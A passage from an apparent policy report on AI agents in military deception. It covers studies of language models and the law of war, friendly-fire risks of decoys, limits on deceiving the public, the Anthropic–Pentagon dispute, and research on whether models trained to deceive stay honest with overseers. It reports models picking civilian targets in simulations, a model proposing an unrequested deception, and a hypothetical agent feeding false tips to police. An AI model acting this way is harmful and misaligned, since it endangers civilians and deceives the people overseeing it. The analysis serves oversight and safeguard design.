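The third option is probably the most practical if the states also repeat the main tests regularly. It would still require lawyers and testers throughout the agent's service, and the United States has been cutting some of this capacity. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the defense secretary ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's legal corps, and that the Pentagon's center for protecting civilians shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025. Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove before deployment that an AI system can operate within the law, and to test it together with the people and procedures around it.

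### Do language models keep to the law of war?

The companies that make language models do not provide this proof. According to Shoker and Dorsey, the safety tests that decide whether a company releases a model do not include questions about the law of war. Outside researchers have begun to test models on it. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, openly asked models for help with violations. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had models act as countries in a simulated crisis. Li and colleagues had models write battle plans, and Johns and colleagues gave models a multiple-choice exam.

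| Study | Test | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mavi and colleagues | 322 requests based on the ICRC's 161 customary rules | 8 | Refused 88.8% to 100% of requests |
| Drinkall | 90 simulated crises of 14 turns each | 3 | Struck a civilian target in 16.7% to 66.7% of simulations |
| Li and colleagues | 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945 | 9 | Complied in 31% to 92% of the cases where a legal constraint applied |
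| Johns and colleagues | 519 questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics | 21 | Answered 81% to 95% correctly |

Knowing the rules does not ensure that a model follows them. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 98.8% of the unlawful requests and answered 95.4% of the exam questions correctly, yet it chose to strike a civilian target in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. One likely reason is that nobody in the simulations asked it to do anything unlawful. One model played all six countries in a crisis, choosing up to three actions per country each turn from a menu of 30 that included strikes on a refugee camp and a civilian hospital. It had to reject these strikes on its own. An agent that chooses its own deceptions would face a task closer to this than to refusing unlawful requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) similarly warns that the refusals Mavi and colleagues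 found are fragile and may not last in longer exchanges or when a model acts more independently.

The worst model, Meta's LLaMA-3.1, struck an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation, out of as many as 252 actions, or about 1.4%. At that rate, an agent that makes hundreds of choices an hour would commit several violations an hour. The average expected death toll of the models' strikes on civilian and dual-use targets also rose as the crisis went on, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

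Drinkall acknowledges that the menu may have encouraged aggression, since half of the options were strikes. The study also has no human players for comparison. It shows that these models will sometimes choose an unlawful option when one is available, but the exact rates are weak evidence of how often they would do so in a real war.

Li and colleagues found the largest differences between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 92% of cases, while three small models that can run on a laptop complied in 31% to 38.5%. When the researchers compressed the small models to make them faster, compliance fell to between 7.5% and 14.5%. This is a problem for deception agents near the front, which may have to run on small computers because the enemy can jam their connection to a larger one.

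Most violations in this study occurred because a model failed to identify a legal constraint that applied, rather than because it identified the constraint and disregarded it. Letting the models reason step by step before answering raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average. Li and colleagues suggest telling a model to list three legal constraints before it recommends a plan. This is easy to do, but it would help only if the model identified a false medical signal as a legal problem.

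#### No separate result for perfidy

None of the four studies reports how often models propose or commit perfidy. Mavi and colleagues come closest, because the ICRC's rules include the bans on perfidy and on misusing signs, and one of their prompts asks how to disguise soldiers as civilians. But they don't publish separate results for each rule. If they spread the prompts evenly across the rules, only 16 of the 322 concerned the eight rules on deception, so a model could have helped with all 16 and still refused 95% of all prompts.

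Drinkall measured only the choice of targets and the expected harm to civilians. Li and colleagues sorted violations into disproportionate force, attacks on protected sites, indiscriminate attacks, restricted weapons and a small miscellaneous group. Johns and colleagues state that their exam does not capture adversarial deception. The newest models in these studies date from early 2026, so current ones may follow the law better, but that would not fill the gap in testing on deception.

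In Li and colleagues' study, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 devised a deception without being asked for one. Its task was to reopen a supply route past a rebel-held building next to a crowded maternity hospital. It proposed "Operation FALSE FLAG", in which government troops would imitate a rebel leader on the radio and order the rebels to take their heavy guns off the roof because helicopters were coming.

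The false order is probably a lawful ruse, because it exploits the rebels' fear of an attack rather than their respect for the law. The researchers did not assess whether the deception was legal. They criticized the plan because the rebels would know that helicopters could not attack in the dust storm, and because it had snipers shoot at fuel cans beside the hospital.

A test for perfidy could use the same kind of scenario but offer the model a lawful deception, such as a forged order, and an unlawful one, such as a false medical signal. Researchers would make the unlawful one more effective and vary the advantage, as in the example of the 100 machines. They could then measure how large the advantage has to be before the model chooses the medical signal, and check whether it tells its commander that the signal is unlawful.

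## How do armed forces avoid fooling their own side, and does this work with AI?

Armed forces try to avoid fooling their own side by putting related deceptions under a single plan and telling a few well-placed officers enough to prevent accidents. This works imperfectly even among people, because anyone who knows enough to spot a clash between a deception and a real operation also knows enough to leak the plan. AI could make these clashes easier to find, since software can compare every false event with every real one. But military systems share sensor data widely and act on it fast, so a false signal could reach a friendly weapon before anyone who knows the truth notices.

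### One plan and one coordinator

The Joint Chiefs of Staff want a central staff to plan and direct each deception, so that every unit involved presents the same story to the enemy. Units may carry out their parts separately if they all follow the same plan. One officer, normally the chief of the information operations cell or the command's deception officer, is the single point of contact. Planners also coordinate with higher, neighboring, subordinate and supporting headquarters, allies, and other government agencies, for which they have to allow extra time.

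Much of this work is stopping friendly forces from accidentally ruining the deception. If planners want an enemy radar to detect a dummy column, friendly forces should not bomb the radar before it does. Deception planners therefore help draw up the target list and weigh how striking each target would harm the deception. In a similar example from NATO, a deception relies on the enemy listening to radio transmissions, so friendly forces must not jam or destroy the enemy's receivers. Planners also use the numbered event schedule to time each false act to fit real operations.

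Liaison officers supply knowledge that the small planning group lacks. Officers from intelligence organizations provide estimates of the enemy and quick feedback on how it is reacting. Officers from the units that will carry out the deception know how those units normally look to an observer, and can start their units' preparations while the main plan is still being written.

According to the U.S. Army, tactical deception is not centrally planned, and a local commander can run a deception on his own once his plan is approved. If two brigades belong to the same corps, the corps has to approve both plans and can see whether they conflict. If the brigades are on either side of a boundary between two corps, different headquarters approve the plans, and only a check between neighbors would reveal that one brigade is feigning strength in a valley where the other is feigning weakness.

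### When the false story comes back

Neutral or friendly forces that don't know about a deception may act on the false story. The Joint Chiefs also warn that a commander may reach the wrong conclusions because his own staff mistook the products of the deception for accurate information.

Armed forces can fool their own side more easily than it might seem. Suppose a unit sends false radio messages about a division that doesn't exist. The enemy believes them and reports the division to headquarters, and friendly codebreakers intercept the report. An analyst who doesn't know about the deception then takes the report as evidence that the division exists. Juan Pujol's early invented reports misled British codebreakers in much the same way.

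The Joint Chiefs tell commands to set up internal processes that identify information generated by a deception and keep it separate from the information used for friendly decisions and public statements. Each command designs its own processes. In the U.S. Army, the intelligence officer helps keep deception material that friendly sensors have picked up by accident from reaching the commander as "valid facts". He can do this only if he knows about the deception and the material passes through his section.

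NATO also assigns the search for enemy deceptions to its intelligence staff. Its deception staff is not supposed to take over that task, because doing so could confuse its own work. The two staffs still have to coordinate, or analysts might spend days exposing their own side's deception.

### Secrecy against coordination

NATO warns that a deception may fool or confuse friendly forces, so it says commanders and personnel should be "briefed thoroughly, but on strict need-to-know basis". The central difficulty is that these two instructions conflict, since thoroughly briefing everyone who might be confused would mean briefing most of the force.

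Planners resist telling more people about a deception because each additional person raises the risk of a leak. If each person who knows has a 1% chance of giving it away, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, with 20 people and about 87% with 200. In practice, the risk varies from person to person.

Keeping a deception secret from one's own forces can cause problems. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that confusion can arise within the force when only a select group knows which actions are purely deceptive, and they ask commanders and staffs to monitor it closely. NATO warns that a commander who doesn't know about a deception may change its target, its story or the resources it depends on. It therefore wants someone to watch the decisions of the boards that coordinate targeting and information activities.

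Armed forces manage the conflict with tiered access. A few people see the whole plan, and others learn only the part that affects them. In a deception with dummy trucks, the commander and the deception officer might know the story and the target. The artillery commander might know only that he must not fire into a certain area between two and four in the morning, and a transport company might know only that it must drive a certain road with its lights on. The lower levels don't need to be told that the plan is a deception, and NATO advises giving it an ordinary operation name and never calling it a deception plan. The signallers under Dover Castle, who didn't know what they were sending, were in the lowest tier of such a system.

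Tiered access works well when planners can foresee who might run into the deception. The artillery commander gets his instruction because planners anticipated that the artillery could be involved, but a patrol that wanders in from a neighboring unit gets none because nobody expected it.

### What failed at Brest

The best-documented failure occurred at Brest in August 1944. The Joint Chiefs attribute it to a lack of coordination, but the details suggest a more complicated mistake than a unit simply being unaware of a deception.

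The 23rd Headquarters Special Troops posed as two tank battalions of the 6th Armored Division and a battalion of artillery. The real division had left Brest two weeks earlier. According to *23rd Headquarters Special Troops*, a history of the unit, the men set up 53 dummy tanks, and a real light tank drove around the area to leave convincing tracks. The light tank came from the 709th Tank Battalion, whose Company D had orders to work with the deception troops.

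The deception convinced the Germans. *Operation BREST (20-27 Aug 1944)*, an archival account, cites an American regiment's intelligence officer, who reported that the Germans installed another 20 to 50 antitank guns afterward. When the Americans attacked on 25 August, Company D advanced from near where the dummies had drawn the Germans' attention. German fire destroyed five of its tanks before the company reached the line where its attack was supposed to start.

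So the company that suffered had been working with the deceivers, and at least some of its men must have known about the dummies. *23rd Headquarters Special Troops* blames either a miscommunication or a misjudgment of what the deception had achieved. A better list of who needed to know could have prevented a miscommunication. It would not have helped an officer who knew about the dummy tanks but did not expect the Germans to move guns to face them. He would have needed to know the enemy's likely reaction and connect it with the route of his own attack. If the intelligence officer's report came in before 25 August, the Americans had evidence of that reaction.

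The archival account calls the episode a "poor use of deception". Company D had been given the best ridge for a tank attack into Brest, so either the deception should have drawn antitank guns elsewhere or the tank attack should have been canceled. Lieutenant Colonel Clifford Simenson, the unit's operations officer, also concluded that the tanks "should not have attacked in that place".

Collisions like this happen partly because a false attack is most believable where a real one would make sense, so deceptions tend to end up on ground that friendly commanders want to use. The Joint Chiefs even suggest basing a deception on an option the commander has rejected for the real operation, because it is already realistic. If the commander later adopts that option, the enemy will already be prepared for it.

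### A false convoy reaches a friendly gun

An AI agent that creates deceptive events could cause this kind of accident much faster. Suppose a brigade wants the enemy to expect an attack on its left, and lets an agent simulate supply traffic there. The brigade's army and its allies share sensor data over a network, and software helps choose targets.

1. At two in the morning the agent sends three small robots along a road through contested ground. Their transmitters imitate the radar echoes and radio chatter of 40 trucks. The agent records the event in its own log.
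2. A neighboring division's surveillance drone detects 40 moving vehicles, and an allied listening post picks up the radio chatter. Both reports go onto the network.
3. Software merges the reports into a single track. Radar and radio agree, so it assigns the track high confidence.
4. The software compares the track with the reported positions of friendly units. It finds no friendly convoy on that road, since none exists, and labels the trucks as probably hostile.
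5. A targeting program recommends an artillery strike. The officer on duty sees 40 trucks, two sources and no friendly forces nearby, and approves it.
6. The guns fire. They destroy the robots and perhaps kill the soldiers following to recover them. The enemy can now locate the guns. He has also watched the Americans shell what he took for an American convoy, which may tell him that it was false.

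The third step goes wrong because the deception is well made. Jones' dilemma, a maxim of American planners, holds that deception gets harder as the target gains sources to check, but that the target is more likely to believe it if the deceiver manipulates many of those sources. The agent made radar and radio agree to convince the enemy, but their agreement also misleads friendly software, which treats the two reports as independent evidence even though both came from the same three robots.

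A check could catch the false convoy at several points. Before the first step, the agent could reserve the road with the operations staff, as a human planner would. This is the safest check, but it takes staff time for every event. At the third step, the merging software could check whether a deception is under way on that road, which would keep the false trucks off everyone's maps. At the fifth step, the targeting program could check whether it must hold fire. This would prevent the strike but leave the trucks on the maps, where another staff may plan around them.

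If the network produces 10,000 tracks a day and 50 become proposed targets, the later check, which covers only the targets, takes 50 queries instead of 10,000. It also involves fewer machines that the enemy could capture. Unless someone has told the duty officer about the deception, he is the weakest check, because he sees only the evidence that misled the software.

NATO doctrine allows for deception aimed at the enemy's machines, since it counts an AI as a possible decision maker. This kind of deception probably carries a greater danger of fooling one's own side, because a signal designed to fool one classifier often fools others that learned from similar data. A soldier who drives past a robot with an antenna knows that it isn't a truck, but a friendly classifier may make the same mistake that the agent wanted the enemy's classifier to make.

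### Several agents, several stories

Two or more agents can tell stories that contradict each other, even if each story is internally consistent. One agent might make it appear that the 6th Armored Division is in the north while another, working for a different headquarters, makes it appear to be in the south. An enemy who sees both will conclude that at least one is false, and may start to doubt everything else he has seen.

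Agents could also deceive each other. If a second agent sees the false convoy on the shared network and takes it for real, it might stage a distraction elsewhere to protect the trucks, wasting decoys and attention. Human staffs could make the same mistake, but normally only once, whereas agents that react to each other every few minutes could build a series of deceptions on the first one.

Agents that learn from the enemy's reactions can also learn the wrong lesson. If the enemy moves a battery of guns toward the convoy's road, each agent may credit its own signals and repeat them, even though one agent's signals had no effect. To work out what caused the move, someone would need a record of all the events the enemy could have seen, which is another reason to have a single plan.

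A shared list of fictitious units would prevent the simplest contradictions. Before an agent displayed a division, it would have to reserve the name, and no other agent could then place that division elsewhere. Contradictions in what the displays imply are harder to catch. Agents may be allowed to show signs of a hurried attack in one sector and of long-term defensive works in the next, but an enemy who sees both may conclude that neither is serious.

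### False material in training data

Armed forces train classifiers on some of the sensor recordings they keep. If nobody marks the recordings of deceptions, the classifiers will learn from those too. Suppose an army records 1,000 real convoys a month, and a deception agent stages three false ones an hour around the clock, or 2,160 in 30 days. About two thirds of the convoys in the archive would be false, and a classifier trained on it would mostly learn what the agent's robots look like.

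Such a classifier would also be worse at recognizing enemy decoys, because similar signals were labeled as trucks in its training data. Written reports could cause similar problems. A planning assistant that searches old intelligence summaries might find reports of the false convoys and conclude that the road can carry heavy traffic, although no truck has ever used it.

When a human staff discovers that it has believed its own deception, an officer can withdraw the report and warn whoever received it. A classifier trained on a false recording is harder to correct, because deleting the recording does not remove what the classifier learned from it. Engineers would normally have to identify the false examples and then retrain the classifier without them.

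Secrecy is an obstacle here, because the engineers who build training sets might never receive the list. A few cleared staff could filter the archive and give the engineers only what remains. The engineers would know that something had been removed, but not what or why.

### Registers, marks and separate data

A restricted register of active deceptions would be the most direct way to protect friendly systems. It would list the place, time and kind of signal for each one. A targeting program would submit a proposed target's position and receive either "hold" or "no restriction". The transmitters could also report what they send, so that the register's completeness doesn't depend only on the agent's own account.

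If the enemy captured the whole register, he would learn every deception under way and could infer which other movements he had seen were real. That risk is a strong reason to keep the register at a rear headquarters and delete entries when they expire. A terminal captured at the front would reveal less, but the enemy could still submit everything he had observed and note which objects produced a "hold".

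An army could reduce that risk by having the register also answer "hold" for real things that its guns must not hit, such as hidden scouts. If the register protected 30 scout teams and 10 false convoys, only one "hold" in four would refer to a deception. But intelligence software has to distinguish the two, because only the scouts belong in its picture. The register would therefore have to give different systems different answers, much as tiered access gives different officers different parts of a plan.

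Friendly behavior can also give a deception away, even if the enemy captures nothing. NATO warns that intelligence collection meant to monitor a deception must not compromise it by paying undue attention to one part of the operation. Undue neglect is just as revealing, because if American drones inspect every convoy except those listed in the register, an observant enemy can find the fakes by watching which convoys the drones skip. Some friendly systems would have to keep treating the false convoy as real in every way except shooting at it.

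Hidden authentication marks would avoid the need for a network connection. The agent could slightly vary the timing of its false radar pulses, in a pattern that looks random to anyone without a secret key. A friendly receiver with the key would detect the pattern and discard the pulses. The method suits electronic signals better than physical decoys, since a photograph of a dummy truck wouldn't show the pattern. The mark would have to remain detectable to friendly receivers despite noise and distortion, without becoming obvious to the enemy.

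A captured receiver would let the enemy pick out the false signals, including any he had recorded earlier under the same key. If the army changed the key daily, he would learn about one day's deceptions instead of a month's. Worse, he could add the mark to his own transmissions, so that American systems classified a real attack as an American trick. Digital signatures like those in the ICRC's proposed emblem would prevent him from forging the mark. He might still copy a marked signal and replay it beside his own tanks, so the signature would have to include the time and place.

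Separate data stores address the slower problem of false reports and training data. The agent's plans, forged messages and logs would go into one store, and the intelligence staff's evidence into another. A friendly drone could still photograph the false convoy, so someone also has to use the agent's log to filter incoming recordings. If the enemy captured the store with the deceptions, he would learn the army's methods and old stories, which could ruin techniques that the army hoped to use again. If he captured the clean store, he could compare it with his own observations and infer that any convoy he had seen but the Americans had removed was probably false.

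A "hold" check for weapons is probably worth having first, because it prevents the mistake that can't be undone and requires very little disclosure. Filtering training data is less urgent and can take place far from the front, where the enemy is less likely to capture the log. Hidden marks carry the most risk, because the enemy might capture any receiver that can read them. They make most sense for brief signals such as radar echoes, which have usually served their purpose by the time the enemy finds the key.

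### Could machines do this better than people?

The first reason to use machines to check deceptive events against real movements is the number of comparisons. If an agent proposes 300 deceptive events in an hour when real units are making 500 movements, there are 150,000 pairs that could conflict. An officer who spent one minute on each would need 2,500 hours. Software can compare times and places for all of them in about a second, and repeat the comparison whenever a real unit changes its route.

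Software could also check plans for conflicts while fewer people see them. A human coordinator has to understand both plans to see that they conflict, so each additional coordinator is another person who could leak them. Software could compare the plans and show a brigade only that a road is unavailable until four o'clock, without revealing whether the reason is a deception, a minefield or another unit's attack. Allies who won't show each other their plans could use cryptographic methods that find the overlap between two lists without revealing the rest. A dishonest ally might still submit invented movements to see which ones produce a conflict, so the system would have to limit the number of queries.

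At Brest, a comparison of this kind would almost certainly have flagged Company D, because its attack's starting point was close to the dummy tanks. The flag might not have saved the company, because someone would still have had to realize that the dummies had drawn antitank guns, and then move or cancel the attack. A notice that reported only the overlap might have looked harmless to an officer who already knew about the dummy tanks.

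Software has the most trouble detecting conflicts between plans that share no place or time. A false message about fuel shortages may undermine a display of strength 50 miles away, and only someone who can guess how the enemy will interpret the two together would notice. A system that holds every plan is also a valuable target. An enemy who broke into it could learn both the deceptions and the real operations they protect, whereas an officer who talks in a tiered system can reveal only his own part.

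The comparison also depends on up-to-date information about real operations, which is hard to supply in battle. If a commander radios an order to attack a different ridge, the software will keep approving false convoys on that ridge until someone enters the new plan.

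## What protects civilians, the press and the public at home?

American doctrine forbids military deception that targets or misleads Congress, the American public or the American news media. Foreign civilians have weaker protection. Planners need a further legal review before they target anyone outside the enemy's military decision-making, and the law of war restricts false information mainly when it threatens civilians with violence or puts them in danger. These limits work best when planners can predict who will receive a false message, which is harder with AI-generated material because it costs little to make and anyone can copy it. AI companies have their own rules against disinformation, but a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 showed that a company that insists on limits may lose the military as a customer.

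### Where the limits on audience come from

The Joint Chiefs of Staff bar deception planners from targeting, misleading or trying to influence Congress, the American public or the American news media, "explicitly or implicitly". The ban covers both planning and execution. The U.S. Army adds the U.S. government as a whole to the list, but elsewhere in its manual it says only that deceptions will not "intentionally target or mislead" these audiences.

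Suppose a planner puts a false report on a public website for an enemy analyst to find, knowing that Americans will read it too. The Army's second wording might allow this because he does not intend to mislead the Americans, but the word "implicitly" in the joint manual probably rules it out. The joint manual normally takes precedence when the two conflict.

The manuals also differ on the source of the rule. The Army attributes it to the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which would be an unusual place for it because the law of war governs how enemies treat each other and the people caught up in a war, not what an army tells its own legislature. The Joint Chiefs cite the same manual for the ban on perfidy but not for this rule. The Army and Joint Chiefs manuals both attribute to policy a closely related rule against misinforming the media in ways that influence American decision makers and public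 opinion, so the limit on audience most likely rests on policy too. The full text of the Department of Defense's instruction on military deception is not public. The department (2013) lists it only by title, as a controlled document.

Congress has also addressed part of this problem in law. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on use of funds for publicity or propaganda purposes*, in force since 2009, bars the Pentagon from spending money on publicity or propaganda within the United States unless a law specifically authorizes it. A similar ban covers the whole government. Protect Democracy (2026), an American nonprofit, traces that ban to 1951 and notes that it extends to private contractors. It adds that violations can lead to the removal of officials or criminal penalties.

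Neither ban mentions deception, and officials have disagreed about what counts as propaganda. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the Department of Health and Human Services had broken the government-wide ban by producing three video news releases about new Medicare drug benefits. The Department of Justice disagreed. The bans apply more clearly to a deliberate campaign to deceive Americans than to a deception aimed abroad that leaks back home.

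Another statute forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. But its definition of covert action excludes traditional military activities, which probably include most battlefield deception.

| Limit | What it rests on | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| No deception that targets or misleads Congress, the American public or American news media | Most likely Pentagon policy | The Pentagon can change its policy without Congress |
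| No use of public affairs to misinform Americans or the international media | Policy | Covers only misinformation that influences American decision makers and opinion |
| No Pentagon money for propaganda within the United States | Statute | Does not define propaganda or mention deception |
| Further legal review before targeting anyone outside enemy military decision-making | Policy | Does not cover bystanders whom nobody targeted |

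### The press as a path to the enemy

The same manuals treat the press as a way to reach the enemy. The U.S. Army's manual repeats the joint definition of a conduit, which includes "foreign and domestic news media". In the Joint Chiefs' example of a simple conduit, a media camera films something and cable television carries the pictures to the target's home. The Army's manual also lists open-source intelligence as a conduit, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that deceptions will not intentionally mislead any open-source publication.

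Perhaps the best way to reconcile these passages is to let reporters see a real event that the military staged to mislead the enemy. Before the 1991 Gulf War, journalists covered the Marines' rehearsals for a landing that never came. Their reports of the rehearsals were accurate, but American viewers could have drawn the same false conclusion as Iraqi commanders, that a landing was coming. A strict reader would say that this misled the American public "implicitly". But the Joint Chiefs ask reviewers to "eliminate, minimize, or mitigate" the chance of influencing Americans, which accepts that some influence may remain.

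Planners also have to consult public affairs officers about any event the press might see. This helps protect the public and keeps those officers from accidentally revealing the deception. The Pentagon's principles of information, in *Public Affairs*, commit the Pentagon to giving accurate information to the public, Congress and the news media. They also allow officials to withhold classified facts, so an officer who knows about a deception can decline to comment without lying.

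An AI agent could go much further than a staged rehearsal by writing the news story itself or sending reporters fake eyewitnesses and photographs. Reporters who watch a rehearsal can still describe truthfully what they saw, which is impossible when the witness is fabricated. A ban on giving journalists fabricated material would therefore be a sensible minimum for AI systems, even if armed forces continue to stage real events in public.

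### What the law of war adds for foreign civilians

The Joint Chiefs note that information often reaches a commander through influential civilians, who may have a formal or informal part in the commander's decisions. A president's security adviser might be one. Lawyers must decide whether such a person is an acceptable target for deception. This review does not directly protect ordinary civilians who believe a false report, because they are not targets of the deception.

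The law of war does not generally forbid lying to civilians. Additional Protocol I lists misinformation as an example of a lawful ruse, and states have long accepted even false propaganda against an enemy population. The main limits on such falsehoods concern their effects on people.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations, a duty the ICRC considers customary law. It is debatable when sending false information counts as a military operation. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol describes military operations as activities that armed forces carry out with a view to combat. A fake evacuation order that clears a road for an attack would seem to qualify, but a false rumor that the enemy's president is corrupt probably would not. Where the duty applies, planners would have to consider where the evacuated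 families will go, but would not necessarily have to give up the deception.

Stricter rules on targeting apply if a false message amounts to an attack, which in the law of war means an act of violence. Brown examines this threshold in a study of digital psychological operations. Few messages would count as attacks, but one that tricked people into drinking contaminated water might, because of its physical effects.

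Article 51 forbids acts or threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. Suppose an AI agent sends every family in a city a message that names their children and says shells will hit their street at dawn. This is a threat of violence even if the army has no shells to fire, and it is unlawful if its main purpose is terror. If the army mainly wants to clear the streets for its tanks, the ban may not apply, although the duty of constant care still would. False news of an epidemic could frighten people just as badly, but this ban does not cover it because it threatens no violence.

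Brown observes that digital technology can now tailor psychological effects to a single person, but that the rules predate the technology and have hardly changed. An army that once dropped the same leaflet on a whole city could now send each resident the threat most likely to frighten them.

Article 51 also forbids using the movements of civilians to shield or impede military operations. This rule is relevant to the CCDCOE's case of the fake Red Cross announcement, whatever the status of the Red Cross name in an app, because the hackers drew thousands of civilians to a bridge and used the crowd to block enemy reinforcements.

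These rules do not cover many harmful falsehoods. *Addressing the Gray Zone Between the Law of War and Information Operations* proposes a ban on information operations against civilians that threaten their survival. The ban would cover disinformation that keeps people from making informed decisions about staying alive, but not operations that cause only inconvenience, irritation or stress. It would cover false news of an epidemic, for example, if the news kept wounded people away from a hospital. However, the ban would apply only to operations directed at civilians, so it would not protect a family that believed a false report meant for soldiers.

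### When a falsehood reaches the wrong people

The best-known wartime deepfake appeared in March 2022, when hackers posted a video on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24 that seemed to show President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. A fake order to enemy troops can be a lawful ruse, but this one spread through a civilian news outlet and then social media, so it reached civilians as well as soldiers. It did little damage because the face and voice were unconvincing, the Ukrainian government had warned people to expect such a fake, and Zelensky quickly responded with a video of his own.

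In a later case, during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a fake video showed Pakistan's military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, seeming to admit that his country had lost two aircraft. According to the investigative group Bellingcat, several Indian news outlets reported the admission as real. The video's creator is not publicly known, and the video may not have been a military deception. But if an Indian unit had made it to discourage Pakistani pilots, it would have misled the Indian public more than the pilots, who could ask their own squadrons. The public at home can be the easiest audience to fool because the false news is often what people there hope to hear.

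False claims can also reach the public through search tools and chatbots. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, and found that they repeated them about a third of the time. A later study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found much lower rates and suggested that chatbots rely on such sites mainly when little else exists on a subject.

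That is only partly reassuring, because military deceptions are often about obscure subjects. Suppose an agent publishes 50 local reports that a bridge near a village has collapsed, to steer an enemy column onto another road. Almost nobody else has written about the bridge, so when a family asks a chatbot for the safest way out of the village, it sends them down the road where the army has prepared an ambush. The staff could delete the reports, but copies might survive in news stories and search results.

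Agents can also send falsehoods to outsiders when nobody planned a deception. Suppose a developer tests an agent on the live internet, and the agent finds a police web form for tips about unsolved crimes. If it submits invented details to complete its task, detectives may spend time on a false lead. The developer may not find out until someone reads the logs, perhaps weeks later.

A stray message like this would be even harder to spot in a deception agent's log, because most of the other messages would be false too. The deception might also end weeks before anyone found the mistake.

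The U.S. Army tells deception staffs to detect and trace unintended consequences. For an AI agent, this would mean watching the enemy and also searching news sites, social media and chatbot answers for its deception stories. Correcting a story publicly would also inform the enemy, but a confidential warning to Congress would at least keep legislators from relying on a false report.

### The rules that AI companies set

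Large AI companies restrict the use of their models for disinformation. OpenAI, for example, has closed accounts that it linked to covert influence campaigns. In 2024 Anthropic relaxed its rules so that some government agencies could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, but it kept its ban on disinformation campaigns.

The companies seem to have written these rules mainly with public campaigns in mind. It is unclear whether a false radio message to an enemy commander would count as disinformation. If it did, the rules would block a deception that the law of war allows. A rule based on who is being deceived would suit military customers better than one based on whether the content is false. A company could then permit false signals to enemy forces and forbid fabricated news. But the company would have trouble checking whether a customer complied, especially on classified networks.

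### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether a supplier can hold the military to any limits, though it was not about deception. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides then failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted it for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

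In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply chain risk. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* notes that this label typically applies to opponents of the United States, such as China. Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

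The government argued that Anthropic's restrictions were unnecessary because military policy or legislation already covered them, and that it could not depend on the company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* describes a warning in a court filing that Anthropic could manipulate its models to undermine the military's use of classified systems. A deception staff would have a practical version of this worry, because if a model produced a poor forgery during an operation, the staff might not know whether the model had failed or had followed a restriction its maker built in. There is also a democratic argument, since voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither controls a company's terms of use.

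Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to back down because he worried that the military could use the company's products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. The company called the designation "arbitrary, capricious and an abuse of discretion". A supplier can decline to sell a product for a use it considers dangerous without claiming authority over the military, and the Pentagon can buy from someone else. On this view, the government was wrong to punish the refusal instead of changing suppliers.

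The courts reached different results because the Pentagon had relied on two separate statutes. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked one designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, calling it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" against a company that had criticized the government in the press. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that she also found nothing to show that Anthropic's insistence on limits might lead to sabotage. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in Northern California ruled against the designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation".

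On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

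The rulings concerned how the government treated a supplier and did not settle whether Anthropic's limits were wise. But in practice, the Pentagon can replace a supplier whose limits it rejects with one that accepts its terms.

The government's argument that existing rules are enough is weaker for deception than it may be for other uses, because the main protection for the American public appears to be a policy that the Pentagon could change by itself, perhaps in secret. A contract for "all lawful purposes" would not prevent that. A supplier's ban on disinformation would add a second check, but an unreliable one, because the supplier can also change its rules and an army can run an open-weight model without anyone's permission. Congress could instead write into law the limit on whom the military may deceive, which would then apply whichever company made the model and which the Pentagon could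 not waive.

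## Can an AI deceive the enemy and stay honest with its own commanders?

No published experiment appears to have trained an AI to deceive an enemy and then tested whether it tells its own commanders the truth. The closest evidence is mixed. Training a language model in one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as hiding flaws in code from its user, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that the behavior is permitted often prevents this, but some of the bad behavior can return when the model's instructions resemble those it saw in training. For now, an army would need ways to check a deception agent's reports without relying on the agent's honesty.

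### What keeps a human deceiver honest

The controls on military deception all assume that the deceiver tells its superiors the truth. A corps commander approves a plan because he thinks it describes what will happen. A duty officer stops a deception when he hears that something has gone wrong. A register of false convoys protects them from friendly fire only if the agent lists every one, and a lawyer investigating a false medical signal needs a log that records it.

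A human deception officer has strong reasons to report honestly to his commanders. He has sworn an oath, and his training taught him whom he may mislead. A false report could end his career or lead to punishment by court-martial. People can also deceive an enemy while staying honest with their own side. Juan Pujol lied to the Germans for years while working openly with his British case officer.

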